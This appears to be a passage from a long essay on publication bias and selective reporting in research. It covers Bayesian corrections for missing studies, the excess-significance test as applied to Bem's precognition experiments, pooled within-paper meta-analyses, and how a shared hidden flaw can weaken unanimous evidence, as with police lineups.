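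### Filling in the missing studies

A different approach is to reconstruct the missing studies, as Givens, Smith and Tweedie (1997) did in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* during a dispute over passive smoking. The US Environmental Protection Agency had concluded in 1992, partly from a meta-analysis, that passive smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies had sued, claiming among other things that publication bias could explain the result.

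Givens and colleagues collected 35 studies of women who had never smoked but whose husbands did. Taken at face value, the studies suggest that these women were about 20% more likely to get lung cancer. Their method estimates the number of unpublished studies and what those studies found, along with the risk itself. A computer starts with a guess at the true risk and at how likely studies with each level of statistical significance are to go unpublished. It simulates a set of unpublished studies from those guesses, re-estimates the risk from the published and simulated studies together, and repeats the process thousands of times. The resulting range of estimates reflects uncertainty about the unpublished studies as well as about the risk.

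They estimated that about ten studies with negative results were missing, along with a similar number that had found a small, non-significant increase in risk. Allowing for these cut the extra risk by about a third. For the American studies alone, allowing for four or five missing studies was enough to lower the estimated extra risk from 17% (95% range 2% to 33%) to 10% (−5% to 29%).

The corrected American range includes zero, but that doesn't mean the tobacco companies were right. The agency had based its conclusion largely on the similarity between passive and active smoking, and nobody seriously disputed that active smoking causes lung cancer. A reader who already thinks it very likely, for that reason, that passive smoking does too needs little further evidence from the meta-analysis, and its best estimate is still a 10% increase in risk. The correction matters more for the size of the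 risk than for whether there is one.

### Averaging over reporting rules

All these estimates depend on a model of how results go missing, and several models may be plausible. Maime Guan and Joachim Vandekerckhove proposed a method that combines four. In the first, journals publish everything, and in the second, they publish only significant results. In the third, they publish non-significant results at a constant lower rate than significant ones. In the fourth, a result's chance of publication falls steadily as its p-value rises above 0.05. The method calculates the probability of the published result under each model, with and without a real effect. It then averages each set of probabilities across the models and takes the ratio of the two averages.

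A simplified version of the averaging uses a single p-value of 0.01 and three equally likely publication rules. The likelihood ratio is 15 if journals publish everything, 2.6 if they publish all significant results and a tenth of the others, and 0.92 if they publish only significant ones. The combined ratio is 1.8, much closer to the lowest figure than to the highest. As with the researcher's budget, a useless drug is far more likely to produce a published success under the stricter rules, so those rules get most of the weight in the average.

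Etz and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project*, applied the four-rule method to a project in which psychologists repeated 100 published studies. They could use 72 of the pairs. They counted evidence as strong if the ratio was at least 10 to 1:

| | Studies with strong evidence for an effect, out of 72 |
| --- | --- |
| Originals at face value | 31 (43%) |
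| Originals after correction | 19 (26%) |
| Replications | 15 (21%) |

The replications needed no correction because the project published all of them. About 92% of the originals had been significant, so even before correction, fewer than half of the significant results were strong evidence. After correction, the originals provided strong evidence about as often as the replications did. Both studies provided strong evidence in only eight pairs, only the original did in 11, and only the replication did in seven. In the 18 pairs where only one study provided strong evidence, that study always had the larger sample.

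Etz and Vandekerckhove conclude that many effects failed to replicate because there had never been much evidence for them, so the failures can be explained without supposing that the replicators missed some important detail of the original experiments. They also point out that the replicators chose their sample sizes using the published effect sizes, which selective publication had inflated, so many replications were too small.

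No replication gave strong evidence that an effect was absent, but that result depends on the prior. Etz and Vandekerckhove used the default bell curve from the optional-stopping examples, so small samples could seldom give strong evidence against an effect. Etz had separately tested the replications against the effects reported in the original studies, and about 20% gave strong evidence for no effect. Unlike the first calculation, this one also counts against an original study that exaggerated an effect, even if a smaller effect is real.

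### The argument over RoBMA

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which Maier, Bartoš and Wagenmakers set out in 2023, extends the averaging to whole collections of studies. It combines models that differ in whether the average effect is zero and in the form of publication bias they assume, and gives more weight to those that fit the published results better. It produces a single estimate of the average effect and a likelihood ratio for whether that effect differs from zero.

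Ulrich Schimmack objects that this can hide real effects. In his blog post *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, he simulated 100 meta-analyses in which the true effects averaged 0.20 standard deviations but varied widely. Journals published every positive result and no negative ones, which removed about a third of the studies. RoBMA's estimate averaged only 0.065. It gave at least 3-to-1 evidence for an average effect of exactly zero in 31 simulations, and for a non-zero average in six.

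This happens because the published results fit more than one explanation. An average effect of 0.20 with many negative results missing would produce much the same positive results as an average near zero with even more missing. RoBMA assigns a 50% prior probability to an average of exactly zero, and its prior for nonzero effects favors small ones. Both assumptions lower the estimate when the data can't distinguish between the explanations. Schimmack also separately ran the two families of models that RoBMA combines. One estimated an average of about 0.06 and the other about 0.42, and RoBMA gave almost all the weight to the first. He would rather report the disagreement than an average that conceals it.

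One simulated scenario can't show how often this happens in real research, and the scenario is a hard one because the journals published no negative results for a model to use. As with the default priors in the dispute over optional stopping, RoBMA's odds would be right on average over literatures that match its prior, half of which have an average effect of zero. In a field where most effects are small but real, the odds will favor no effect too strongly. Besides trying other priors, a reader can look at the estimates from the separate models.

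Selection models make other assumptions that matter just as much. *Modeling Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses*, another post on Schimmack's blog, reports simulations in which some studies had no effect and the rest had a real one. A standard selection model gave biased estimates. It assumes that true effects follow a single bell curve, and this mixture doesn't.

### Attempts that leave no trace

Better models can't always solve the problem. As described earlier, one form of selective publication leaves no trace in the published results. *When is p-hacking detectable?* proves that the same can be true of the number of attempts.

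Two fields can publish identical distributions of results even though their average true effects differ. In the first field, true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one standard error, and each researcher runs the same study twice and reports the higher result. A reported z-score is then a true effect drawn from the bell curve plus the larger of two random errors. In the second field, every researcher runs one study and reports it, and the true effects happen to be distributed like the larger of two random errors. A reported z-score is then the same sum, except that the bell curve now supplies the random error and the larger of the two draws is the true effect. The average true effect is zero in the first field and 0.56 standard errors in the second.

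The proof covers any number of attempts. As long as the true effects contain a bell-shaped component with a standard deviation of at least one standard error, nobody can tell from the z-scores whether researchers reported their only result or the best of 100. If the drug never works, reporting the best of many attempts can be detected. The best of eight results then has a variance of 0.37, while results reported without selection always have a variance of at least 1, because random error alone contributes that much. Running a second study only when the first fails, and reporting the better one, can also be detected, because it causes a jump in the number of results at the significance threshold.

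Another undetectable practice, which requires no extra studies, is to report the effect honestly but choose the smaller of two standard errors, one of which is wrong. If the wrong one is half the size of the right one, useless drugs will appear to have a significant effect in one direction or the other 33% of the time instead of 5%. The published z-scores will look exactly like those from a field with honest reporting and many large effects.

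Even detectable selection is hard to find when few researchers practise it. With 10,000 published results and a wide range of true effects, no valid test can reliably detect selective reporting by roughly 1% of researchers, because a slight change in the true effects would explain the results equally well. The same work introduces a test that will find any detectable form of selection given enough data, by checking whether the published results could have arisen without selective reporting. The test found distortions in a set of 19,155 results from top economics journals and none in a set of 17,680 from large medical trials. The economics finding is evidence of selective reporting, but the medical finding shows only that the results could be explained without it, not that the trials were free of it.

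### Bounds that need only the missing fraction

Since the published results can't always reveal the reporting rule, John Copas and Dan Jackson asked in 2004 how bad things could be under the worst possible one. Their bound needs the fraction of studies that journals published, *p*, and one assumption, which is that large studies are at least as likely to be published as small ones. If all studies are the same size, the published average can exceed the true effect by at most:

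φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*)) / *p* standard errors

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point with a fraction *p* of the curve below it. The formula gives the average of the top fraction *p* of a bell curve, because the exaggeration is greatest when journals publish only the highest results. It is at most 0.80 standard errors if they publish half of all studies, 1.75 if they publish a tenth, and 2.06 if they publish a twentieth.

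The three p-values of 0.01 have an average z-score of 2.33. If five other studies are missing, journals published three-eighths of the studies, and the bound on the bias from selective publication is 1.0. Apart from ordinary chance error, the true effect is then at least 1.3 standard errors, about half of the 2.49 assumed for 80% power. An estimate halfway between no effect and the expected effect fits the nearly even odds calculated earlier for five hidden failures.

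Copas and Jackson applied their bound to 14 randomised trials of corticosteroids for preventing deaths among premature babies. The treatment cut the odds of death by about 38%. If the trials were all the same size, then even in the worst case, unpublished results would remove the whole benefit only if journals had published about a third of the trials, leaving about 28 unpublished. Rosenthal's formula would give a fail-safe number of about 71 for the same data. The worst-case number is much smaller because it allows for unpublished results as unfavourable as they could be.

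But Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* that the assumption that larger studies are at least as likely to be published as smaller ones can fail. When true effects vary between studies and journals select for statistical significance, a small study may have a better chance of publication than a large one, because its result varies more by chance and can cross the significance threshold that way. In the corticosteroid data, several standard models of publication bias gave corrections larger than the bound allows.

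Hu and colleagues calculate a wider bound that covers both kinds of selection. In their simulations, it was mostly between one and three times as wide as the original bound. If the correct bound for the corticosteroid trials were twice as wide as the original, about seven hidden trials could account for the whole benefit, instead of 28.

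## Can a set of studies be too successful?

Readers can sometimes tell that studies are missing, without estimating how many, because the ones they see fail too rarely. Psychologists began to take this seriously after the Cornell social psychologist Daryl Bem published *Feeling the Future* (2011) in a leading journal. The paper reported evidence that people can sense the future, with significant results in eight of its nine experiments, which had more than 1,000 participants in total.

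### Nine experiments on precognition

Bem reversed the order of events in familiar psychological effects, so that participants responded before the supposed cause occurred. In the first experiment, 100 students looked at two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess. The students were right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures (p = 0.01) and 49.8% of the time for other pictures. In the eighth experiment, students saw 48 words, typed the ones they could remember, and then practised 24 words that the computer picked at random. They had remembered slightly more of the words they later practised than of the others (p = 0.029).

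The sixth experiment tested two predictions, so there are ten main p-values, all one-sided: 0.01, 0.009, 0.007, 0.014, 0.014, 0.037, 0.039, 0.096, 0.029 and 0.002. Bem planned on at least 100 participants per experiment, which gives 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.25 standard deviations, the size he expected from earlier research on psychic abilities. If we use one p-value from each of the nine experiments and assume 80% power, the likelihood ratio is about 750 million to 1 in favour of precognition. Someone who had thought the chance of precognition was one in a billion would now have to give it nearly even odds.

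That figure assumes that readers saw everything. In his article's section on the file drawer, Bem writes that the experiments required extensive pilot testing and that researchers try and discard many procedures along the way. He lists three sets of omitted results, including a small experiment that used clearly visible pictures and found nothing, but he does not say there how many pilot tests there were.

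The effect sizes are also odd. The largest, 0.42 standard deviations, came from the ninth experiment, which had only 50 participants, and the smallest, 0.09, came from the seventh, which had 200. According to Schimmack, the psychologist James Alcock found a nearly perfect negative correlation between sample size and effect size across the experiments. This would happen if researchers stopped collecting data once a result was significant, or kept only experiments with significant results, because a small sample reaches significance only when the effect in it is large.

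### What the replications found

FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists eight attempts to repeat parts of Bem's work. Seven failed and one had mixed results. Ritchie and colleagues tried the word-recall experiment three times, with a total of 150 people, and got a combined p-value of 0.83. Data from Wagenmakers and colleagues favoured no effect by 16.6 to 1 with a default prior, and by 6.2 to 1 with a prior that Bem and two co-authors had proposed.

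These failures didn't persuade Bem's supporters. A meta-analysis he co-wrote, *Feeling the future* (2015), combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and concluded that the effect was real. The Hungarian psychologist Zoltán Kekecs then organised a replication that both sides helped to design. Its panel of 29 experts included 15 who believed in the effect, Bem among them, and 14 sceptics, according to *The Transparent Psi Project* (2023), an article in The Skeptic by a panel member. After two rounds of review, the panel agreed that the plan was immune to virtually all questionable research practices. The replication repeated the curtain experiment because Bem's meta-analysis had found the largest effect there, across 14 studies with 863 participants.

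This replication found no effect, and Bayesian Spectacles' *The Psi of Eros* describes it as dwarfing all the others. A note added later to Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) quotes the project's conclusion that the earlier positive results probably came from "recognized methodological biases rather than ESP".

*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three more studies of the curtain experiment with further controls. The first did not find Bem's effect but produced an unplanned result. The second confirmed that result with high statistical power, but the third did not confirm it. Walleczek and colleagues think it more likely that there is no real effect.

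### Effect A and effect B

Before most of these replications, Gregory Francis, a psychologist at Purdue University, argued that the original results already gave reason for doubt. He compared effect A, Bem's precognition, which was significant in nine of ten tests, with effect B, which was significant in ten of 19 experiments. Effect B is more credible, even though it looks weaker, because experiments with about 50% power should fail about half the time.

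If each experiment has 50% power, a success multiplies the odds in favour of an effect by 10 and a failure multiplies them by 0.53. The combined ratio is then about 530 million to 1 for effect A and 31 million to 1 for effect B. Both would be overwhelming evidence if the researchers reported every experiment. But if there is a 1% chance that the researchers behind effect A would have kept going until they had nine successes, then reported them with only one failure, effect A's ratio falls to about 2 to 1. This happens for the same reason that slight suspicion greatly weakened the evidence from three p-values of 0.01 in a row. Effect B keeps nearly all of its 31 million, because a researcher who hides failures is unlikely to publish nine of them.

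People overestimate how often small studies give significant results, as Bem's own article illustrates. He describes a question that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked colleagues: if an experiment with 20 people gives a significant result (z = 2.23), how likely is it that a further ten people will give one by themselves? The median answer was 85%, but the correct answer is about 48%. Bem used this to warn replicators not to expect too much from small studies, and the warning also applies to his original experiments.

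### A test for excess significance

John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos turned the idea into a formal test in 2007. The test uses the published results to estimate the size of the effect, and from that the power of each study. The sum of the powers is the expected number of significant results. If many more are significant, something is probably wrong with how the researchers ran or reported the studies. For example, ten studies with 50% power should produce about five significant results, and all ten will be significant only about once in a thousand times (0.5^10 = 1/1,024). By convention, a probability below 0.1 counts as a warning.

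Francis calculated a probability of 0.058 for Bem's ten tests, which is roughly the chance of at least nine successes in ten at 62% power. At the 80% power Bem planned for, that chance is 38%, which is not unusual. The warning therefore depends on estimating power from the results instead of using the planned power.

*Why most Multiple-Study Articles are False*, Schimmack's annotated version of a paper he published in 2012, also includes Bem's predictions about personality, for a total of 19 tests, 14 of them significant. He calculated a 99.97% probability that a fully reported set would contain more failures than Bem's did. He had called this number the "magic index", but Bem, who reviewed the paper, asked him through the journal's editor to change the name to "incredibility index".

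Francis calculated 0.058 and Schimmack 0.0003 for the same article. Valen Johnson, a statistician who commented on Francis's work, objected that analysts have a lot of freedom in deciding which tests matter. The gap between the two figures supports his objection, although both suggest that the article reported too many successes.

The test rarely raises false alarms. In *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias*, Francis simulated 1,000 fully reported sets of ten experiments, with about 50% power. The test flagged 55 sets when it used the true effect size, but only five when it estimated the effect from the data, as it does in practice. It flagged fewer because sets with many successes also tend to have large estimated effects, which make the successes look less surprising.

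The test also misses a lot, so passing it is not much reassurance. Hiding failures inflates the published effects, and therefore the estimated power. A p-value exactly at the threshold corresponds to an estimated power of 50%, so if three equally large studies all barely succeed, the estimated probability of three successes is 0.125, which is too high to trigger a warning. For the row of three p-values of 0.01, the estimated power is 75% per study and the probability of three successes is 0.43. It would take nine such results to trigger a warning, although a 3% suspicion of selective reporting was enough to make that row of three weaker evidence than the mixed one.

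Schimmack's paper also covers a far less controversial claim, that self-control uses up blood glucose. In 2007, Gailliot and colleagues supported it with nine significant results from nine studies, which had only 359 participants in total. Schimmack's index was above 99% for these studies too. A later study with 180 people reproduced the first result but not the third to sixth.

He advises running fewer, larger studies. For an 80% chance that five studies all succeed, each needs 96% power. Demonstrating a small effect seven times would take more than 10,000 participants. Bem could instead have put 1,000 people into one experiment with ten variations, which would have had more than 99.9% power to detect the effect he expected.

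### Don't we already know that studies are missing?

Etz, in *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?* (2014), thinks the test is unnecessary because nearly every scientist already knows that journals favour significant results. He argues that every literature therefore has some bias, so whenever the test finds none, it has missed some. Bias also doesn't make a finding worthless, just as Etz can believe that his friends enjoyed a party even though he knows they exaggerate their stories. He would rather know how much the published effect is exaggerated, which the test doesn't measure.

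*P-curve vs. Excessive Significance Test* (Simonsohn, 2014) makes a similar point with data. Thirty-six laboratories had repeated a famous experiment in which people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and 31 of them got a significant result. Simonsohn dropped the five failures and ran the excess significance test on the other 31. It correctly indicated that some studies were missing (p = 0.03). But the effect is real, and p-curve, his own method, correctly showed that the 31 results had evidential value. He calls the excess significance test's inference pointless, because it is about researchers' behaviour and we do science to learn about the world.

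Francis replied in an email that Schimmack later published in Replication Index's *DataColada*. He pointed out that Simonsohn knew about the missing studies because he had removed them himself. With all 36 studies included, the expected number of successes is 31.08, the laboratories got 31, and the p-value is 0.97. In the comments under Etz's post, Francis added that knowing a field is biased doesn't tell anyone which articles to distrust. He asked why Etz, if he believed every study was biased, wasn't calling for nearly all of them to be retracted. Etz answered that biased studies can still be valid, and Francis conceded that they sometimes are.

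Simonsohn is right that a warning from the test doesn't make an effect false. But a reader judging whether the effect is real also needs to consider whether the researcher hides failures. Suppose a researcher reports five significant results in a row from studies with 50% power, and the reader starts with a 10% suspicion that the researcher is selective. If the effect is real, an honest researcher gets five out of five once in 32 times, while a selective one can always show them, so the suspicion rises to 78%. Allowing for the initial 10% suspicion also lowers the likelihood ratio for the effect from 100,000 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. Francis says he considered developing a Bayesian version of the test that would compare these probabilities, but the Bayesian colleagues he consulted were sceptical.

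P-curve assumes that readers see only significant results, so its users don't have to guess how much to suspect selective reporting. It can still go wrong, as it did with Bem's subject, precognition. In the 2015 meta-analysis, p-curve estimated a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations across the whole collection and 0.24 in the independent replications, but the study that believers and skeptics designed together found no effect. Schimmack complains that although p-curve has more than 1,000 citations, only a handful of articles have used it to show a lack of evidential value.

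### Which papers to test, and when to stop

Simonsohn also accused Francis of selective reporting, the practice Francis was criticising. Francis had published a series of critiques of particular articles, all using the same test, and presumably had not written up the articles that the test did not flag. Johnson likewise asked how many articles Francis had looked at before choosing one. Francis answered that each critique draws a conclusion about a single article and includes all of its relevant experiments. He warned readers not to use these critiques to estimate how common bias is. To estimate that, he had systematically tested articles from two journals, and the test flagged 83% of those in *Science* and 82% of those in *Psychological Science*.

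Francis has the stronger argument. His critiques resemble the 1,000 drugs that researchers tested once each. The articles that passed his test are about different experiments, so leaving them out doesn't change what a warning means for the one that failed. Choosing which of an article's tests to analyze is a bigger problem, because an analyst could try several selections on the same data.

Richard Morey objects that the test treats the number of experiments as fixed, although researchers usually look at one result before planning the next experiment. Suppose a laboratory runs experiments until one fails, then publishes all of them, including the failure. If each experiment has 40% power and the fifth is the first to fail, the set has four successes and one failure. The chance of at least four successes in five experiments is 8.7%, so the test flags the set even though the laboratory published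 everything. Morey calculates that when power is 40% or less, the test flags every such set of five or more experiments.

Francis replied that such errors would be very rare, and in one sense they are, since only 2.6% of these laboratories would reach a fifth experiment. But if journals prefer long series, readers will mostly see results from the few that do, a problem similar to accumulation bias.

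Francis also thinks that a researcher can report everything and still claim too much. He imagines six experiments with 50 people in each group, four of them significant (p = 0.04, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.02) and two not (p = 0.3 and 0.2). The researcher publishes all six but says the two failures show the limits of the theory. Someone repeating all six would get the same pattern of successes and failures about 7% of the time. If the researcher had counted the two as failures of the theory, a repeat would only have to produce at least four significant results, which would happen 24% of the time. The theory fits the results too closely because the researcher came up with it after seeing them.

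### When mixed results are good evidence

If a perfect record is suspicious, researchers should feel free to publish their failures. Lakens and Etz wrote their paper partly to encourage this, since two successes in three studies can favour an effect by 54 to 1, and three in six by 38 to 1.

Failures are also more common than many researchers think. Four studies with 80% power all succeed only 41% of the time. Even six studies with 89% power include at least one failure slightly more than half the time. Lakens and Etz note that many estimates put the average power in psychology at around 50%, so past research should have produced mixed results very often.

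The likelihood ratios hold only if the false positive rate is 5%. Lakens and Etz consider a study with 70% power, where a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 14 to 1 in favor of a real effect. P-hacking that raises the false positive rate to 20% also raises the power to 89%, because it makes some nonsignificant studies of real effects significant. They give the new ratio as 3.6 to 1, although 0.89 divided by 0.20 is closer to 4.5. If p-hacking raises the false positive rate to 50%, the power rises to 97% and the ratio falls to 1.9 to 1.

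Selective reporting weakens the evidence from mixed results more than the evidence from a single success. With 70% power and honest testing, three successes in six favour the effect by 86 to 1. With the 20% false positive rate, they count against it by about 4 to 1, because a real effect tested so loosely should nearly always succeed. Even running three tests without correction, which raises the false positive rate to 14%, means that two successes in three favour the effect by 7 to 1 instead of 54 to 1.

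### Runs of p-values between 0.025 and 0.05

A run of significant results can also look suspicious because all of them are barely significant. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht asked how many p-values between 0.025 and 0.05 in one paper should worry a reader, and Lakens worked it out in a 2015 blog post. Such values are most common when the power is about 56%, and even then only 11% of studies produce one, so two in a row happen at most 1.2% of the time.

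Morey pointed out that researchers usually run a second study only if the first succeeded. If the effect is real, about 21% of successful first studies have a p-value between 0.025 and 0.05, as do 11% of second studies, so both p-values fall in that range in 2.3% of two-study papers. If there is no effect, the same calculation gives 1.25%. Lakens concludes that two such results favour a real effect by only 1.84 to 1.

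This understates the evidence for a reader starting from scratch, because it leaves out the first study's success. Without that adjustment, each p-value gives a ratio of 0.11/0.025, or 4.4 to 1, and the two together give about 19 to 1. The decision to run a second study depended on a result the reader can see, so it cancels out of the ratio. The 1.84 is the right figure if the researchers repeated the first study until it worked.

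A commenter objected that Lakens had calculated how often honest researchers get two such p-values, whereas Inzlicht wanted to know how likely researchers with two such p-values are to be honest. Someone calculated in reply that if biased researchers produce the pattern half the time and honest ones 1% of the time, about 98% of papers with the pattern are biased. That assumes biased and honest papers are equally common overall. If only a tenth of papers are biased, the figure is about 85%.

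Lakens suggests that an editor who sees such a pattern should accept the paper in principle and ask for one more replication, promising to publish it whatever the result. He also warns readers to choose the range of p-values before looking at the data. Another commenter thought the range was too narrow, since p-hacking often produces p-values below 0.025.

### Pooling the studies in one paper

Researchers with mixed results often combine them in a meta-analysis of their own studies. Lakens and Etz recommend this, provided the false positive rate is under control. Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues argue in *99% Impossible* (2019) that this condition almost never holds and that even slight selection makes the method useless.

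A 2015 paper by Tuk and colleagues reported 18 studies, only two of them significant (p = 0.046 and 0.038). Pooling all 18 gave a z-score of 3.81 (p < 0.001). The editor who accepted the paper called it his favourite. If the researchers made no choices after seeing the results, his enthusiasm makes sense, because a useless treatment would produce a z-score that high only about once in 14,000 times.

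Now suppose that researchers run two analyses of every study and report the one with the higher result, even if it isn't significant. For a treatment that does nothing, this raises the average z-score from 0 to 0.56. In one study that hardly matters, and the chance of a significant result in the desired direction goes from 2.5% to 4.9%. But pooling shrinks the random errors while the bias stays the same. The combined z-score grows with the square root of the number of studies:

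| Number of studies pooled | Average combined z-score, useless treatment | Chance that the pooled result is significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.56 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.26 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.78 | 42% |
| 20 | 2.52 | 75% |
| 40 | 3.57 | 97% |

With this much selection, 18 studies of a useless treatment would reach 3.81 about 4% of the time. Vosgerau and colleagues also simulated researchers who try up to four related analyses. If this practice raises a single study's false positive rate from 2.5% to 6%, a meta-analysis of ten studies is wrongly significant 52% of the time. If the rate rises to 8%, the meta-analysis is wrongly significant 83% of the time.

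Leaving out studies has a similar effect. Researchers who run eight studies of a useless treatment, with no p-hacking, and pool the best five will get a significant result 19% of the time. If they also choose the better of two analyses for each study, they will get one 65% of the time. Vosgerau and colleagues think that persuading researchers to publish some of their failures may make things worse, because researchers will tend to choose the most favourable ones. For example, a study with p = 0.049 looks stronger if its author adds a second study with p = 0.20 in the same direction, because the two together give p = 0.021. If the author also adds a third study with p = 0.20 in the opposite direction, the combined result is no longer significant.

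They don't think researchers have to be dishonest for this to happen. Someone who measures two outcomes and finds an effect on only one will naturally conclude that this outcome was the better measure. Someone whose study fails can usually find a flaw in its design, and may well be right.

A reviewer suggested that researchers might p-hack only to reach significance, and return to their original analysis if they fail. The bias would then be smaller, as in the earlier examples of slow p-hacking, where only results near the threshold changed. Vosgerau and colleagues reply that a researcher who prefers the better-looking analysis when writing up a study will probably still prefer it when pooling studies.

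They accept a meta-analysis within a paper only if the researchers registered every study in advance, followed the plans, and decided which studies to include before running any of them. Large replication projects, in which many laboratories run the same experiment, meet these conditions.

A false result of this kind is hard to remove once it is in print. Vosgerau and colleagues took simulated ten-study papers that were wrongly significant and added a new, unbiased study as large as all ten originals together. More than half of the combined results were still significant. When they instead repeated all ten studies at the original size, 47% were still significant.

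## Can evidence be too strong when nothing has been left out?

Vosgerau and colleagues accept large replication projects because every laboratory's result goes into the analysis. But the laboratories all follow the same instructions, so if the instructions contain a mistake, they will all repeat it. Their agreement can then be misleading even though every result is reported. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated how quickly a small chance of a shared mistake weakens a unanimous result.

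### Unanimous witnesses

One of their examples is the police lineup, in which a witness tries to pick out a criminal from a row of people. The row contains one suspect and several *fillers*, people the police know to be innocent. Gunn and colleagues took their error rates from an experiment with a simulated crime. When the culprit was in the lineup, 48% of witnesses failed to pick him, so in the model a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time. When he was absent, 80% of witnesses picked somebody. If those picks are spread evenly over the six people in the lineup, an innocent suspect has a 13.3% chance of being picked.

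The model then adds a hidden failure. In a small fraction *c* of lineups, something makes the suspect stand out, such as fillers who don't fit the description of the criminal. Every witness then has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If *n* witnesses all pick the suspect:

likelihood ratio for guilt = [(1 − c) × 0.52ⁿ + c × 0.9ⁿ] / [(1 − c) × 0.133ⁿ + c × 0.9ⁿ]

The formula has the same form as the one for row B, with the chance of a biased lineup in place of the chance of a selective researcher.

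| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | No lineups biased | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | 59 | 58 | 15 |
| 5 | 900 | 380 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 810,000 | 42 | 1.4 |
| 13 | 48 million | 9.0 | 1.1 |

Ten witnesses will all pick a guilty suspect from a fair lineup only about once in 700 times, but from a biased lineup they will all pick the suspect about a third of the time, guilty or not. Suppose 1% of lineups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent. Ten unanimous witnesses then raise the probability of bias to 83%, and identifications from a biased lineup are not evidence of guilt. Unanimous identifications are never more than 15 times as likely when the suspect is guilty as when the suspect is innocent, so the probability of guilt can't reach 95%, however many witnesses agree.

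Some disagreement makes the evidence much stronger. With the same 1% failure rate, the evidence favours guilt by 4.4 to 1 if nine of ten witnesses pick the suspect, and by about 280 to 1 if six do, which is the highest ratio ten witnesses can give. Six picks are close to the five or so expected from a fair lineup with a guilty suspect, and a biased lineup would almost never produce so few.

Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud that a court of 23 judges must acquit a defendant if all of them find him guilty. With estimates of jury accuracy and the same 1% failure rate, 23 guilty votes favour guilt by only 1.4 to 1, whereas 17 favour it by about 28,000 to 1. These figures are rough, since judges who discuss a case don't vote independently. The Talmud passage gives a different reason for the rule, which is that the court has to wait a day in the hope of finding new points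 for the defence.

### Gelman's objection

A news report on this work, *Why too much evidence can be a bad thing* (2016), states that as more witnesses agree, their chance of being correct falls until it is no better than a random guess. Gelman replied in a blog post, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, that this doesn't make sense. He suspected that the conclusion depended heavily on an assumption about independence. He also found no data on real lineups in the paper and was disturbed by how willing everyone was to apply the mathematics to them.

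The news report's wording is part of the problem. In the model, the witnesses' agreement becomes worthless, but it never counts against guilt. The probability of guilt falls back to 50% only because it started there. If other evidence had already made guilt 90% likely, ten unanimous witnesses would leave it at about 93%.

Gelman is right that the result depends on its assumptions, most importantly that a single flaw affects every witness. If ten witnesses saw ten separately arranged lineups, each with its own 1% chance of bias, their agreement would favour guilt by about 500,000 to 1. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that police might run the procedure properly for some witnesses and not for others.

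They also assume that witnesses at a biased lineup are equally likely to pick a guilty suspect and an innocent one. Suppose instead that witnesses at a biased lineup pick a guilty suspect 95% of the time and an innocent one 85% of the time. With a 1% failure rate, the ratio is 17 to 1 with three witnesses and falls to 3.8 to 1 with ten. It then rises, and is above 17 to 1 again with 26 witnesses.

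Real lineups are biased far more often than 1% of the time. Steblay and Wells (2020), in *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*, examined the results of a standard test on samples drawn from 1,548 lineups. In this test, researchers give the witness's description to people who never saw the crime and ask them to guess which person is the suspect. Depending on the jurisdiction, between 33% and 68% of the sampled lineups were biased toward the suspect.

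A lineup can fail that test without coming near 90%, though. If half of all lineups were mildly biased, so that witnesses picked a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one 30% of the time, ten unanimous witnesses would still favour guilt by about 1,300 to 1, and each further witness who agreed would raise those odds. This is much weaker evidence than the 810,000 to 1 for fair lineups, but it isn't a reversal. A reversal requires a flaw severe enough to hide nearly all the difference between guilty and innocent suspects.

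The reversal could matter even with few witnesses, although a commenter on Gelman's post doubted that there are ever enough. If one lineup in ten were as badly biased as in the model, the ratio would peak at 3.3 to 1 with only two witnesses. According to the Innocence Project's *Reevaluating Lineups*, more than one witness picked the same innocent person in 38% of the misidentification cases that DNA tests later exposed. Those are all wrongful convictions, so the figure doesn't show how often agreeing witnesses are wrong. Witnesses can also make the same mistake without anyone behaving badly. Another commenter pointed out that if 100 witnesses noticed only blond hair, their agreement shows only that the culprit was blond.

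Gunn and colleagues give another example that fits their model better. Encryption software needs large prime numbers, and it often tests a number by repeating a check that a non-prime passes at most one time in four. After 64 repetitions, the chance of accepting a non-prime should be at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a cosmic ray can flip a bit in the computer's memory and make the program accept every number. They estimate the probability of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. After 21 repetitions, a memory fault is about as likely as a non-prime passing every check, so the other 43 repetitions barely reduce the risk of accepting a non-prime.

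### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

Jaynes considered a similar problem in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his book *Probability Theory*. In the 1940s the mathematician Samuel Soal tested whether Gloria Stewart could tell which of five cards another person was looking at. She was right 9,410 times in 37,100 guesses, which is 25.8 standard deviations above the 7,420 or so expected by chance. The data are about 10¹³⁶ times as probable if her success rate was 25.4%, her actual score, as they are if she was only guessing.

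Jaynes put the prior probability of telepathy at about one in ten billion, which a factor of 10¹³⁶ would easily overcome. He still didn't believe in it, because the published report could have come about in other ways. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, Stewart might have used a hidden mirror, or Soal might have left out Stewart's bad days or invented the whole thing. Jaynes called all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended it. Each could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could, so the data multiply the probability of each by roughly the same factor.

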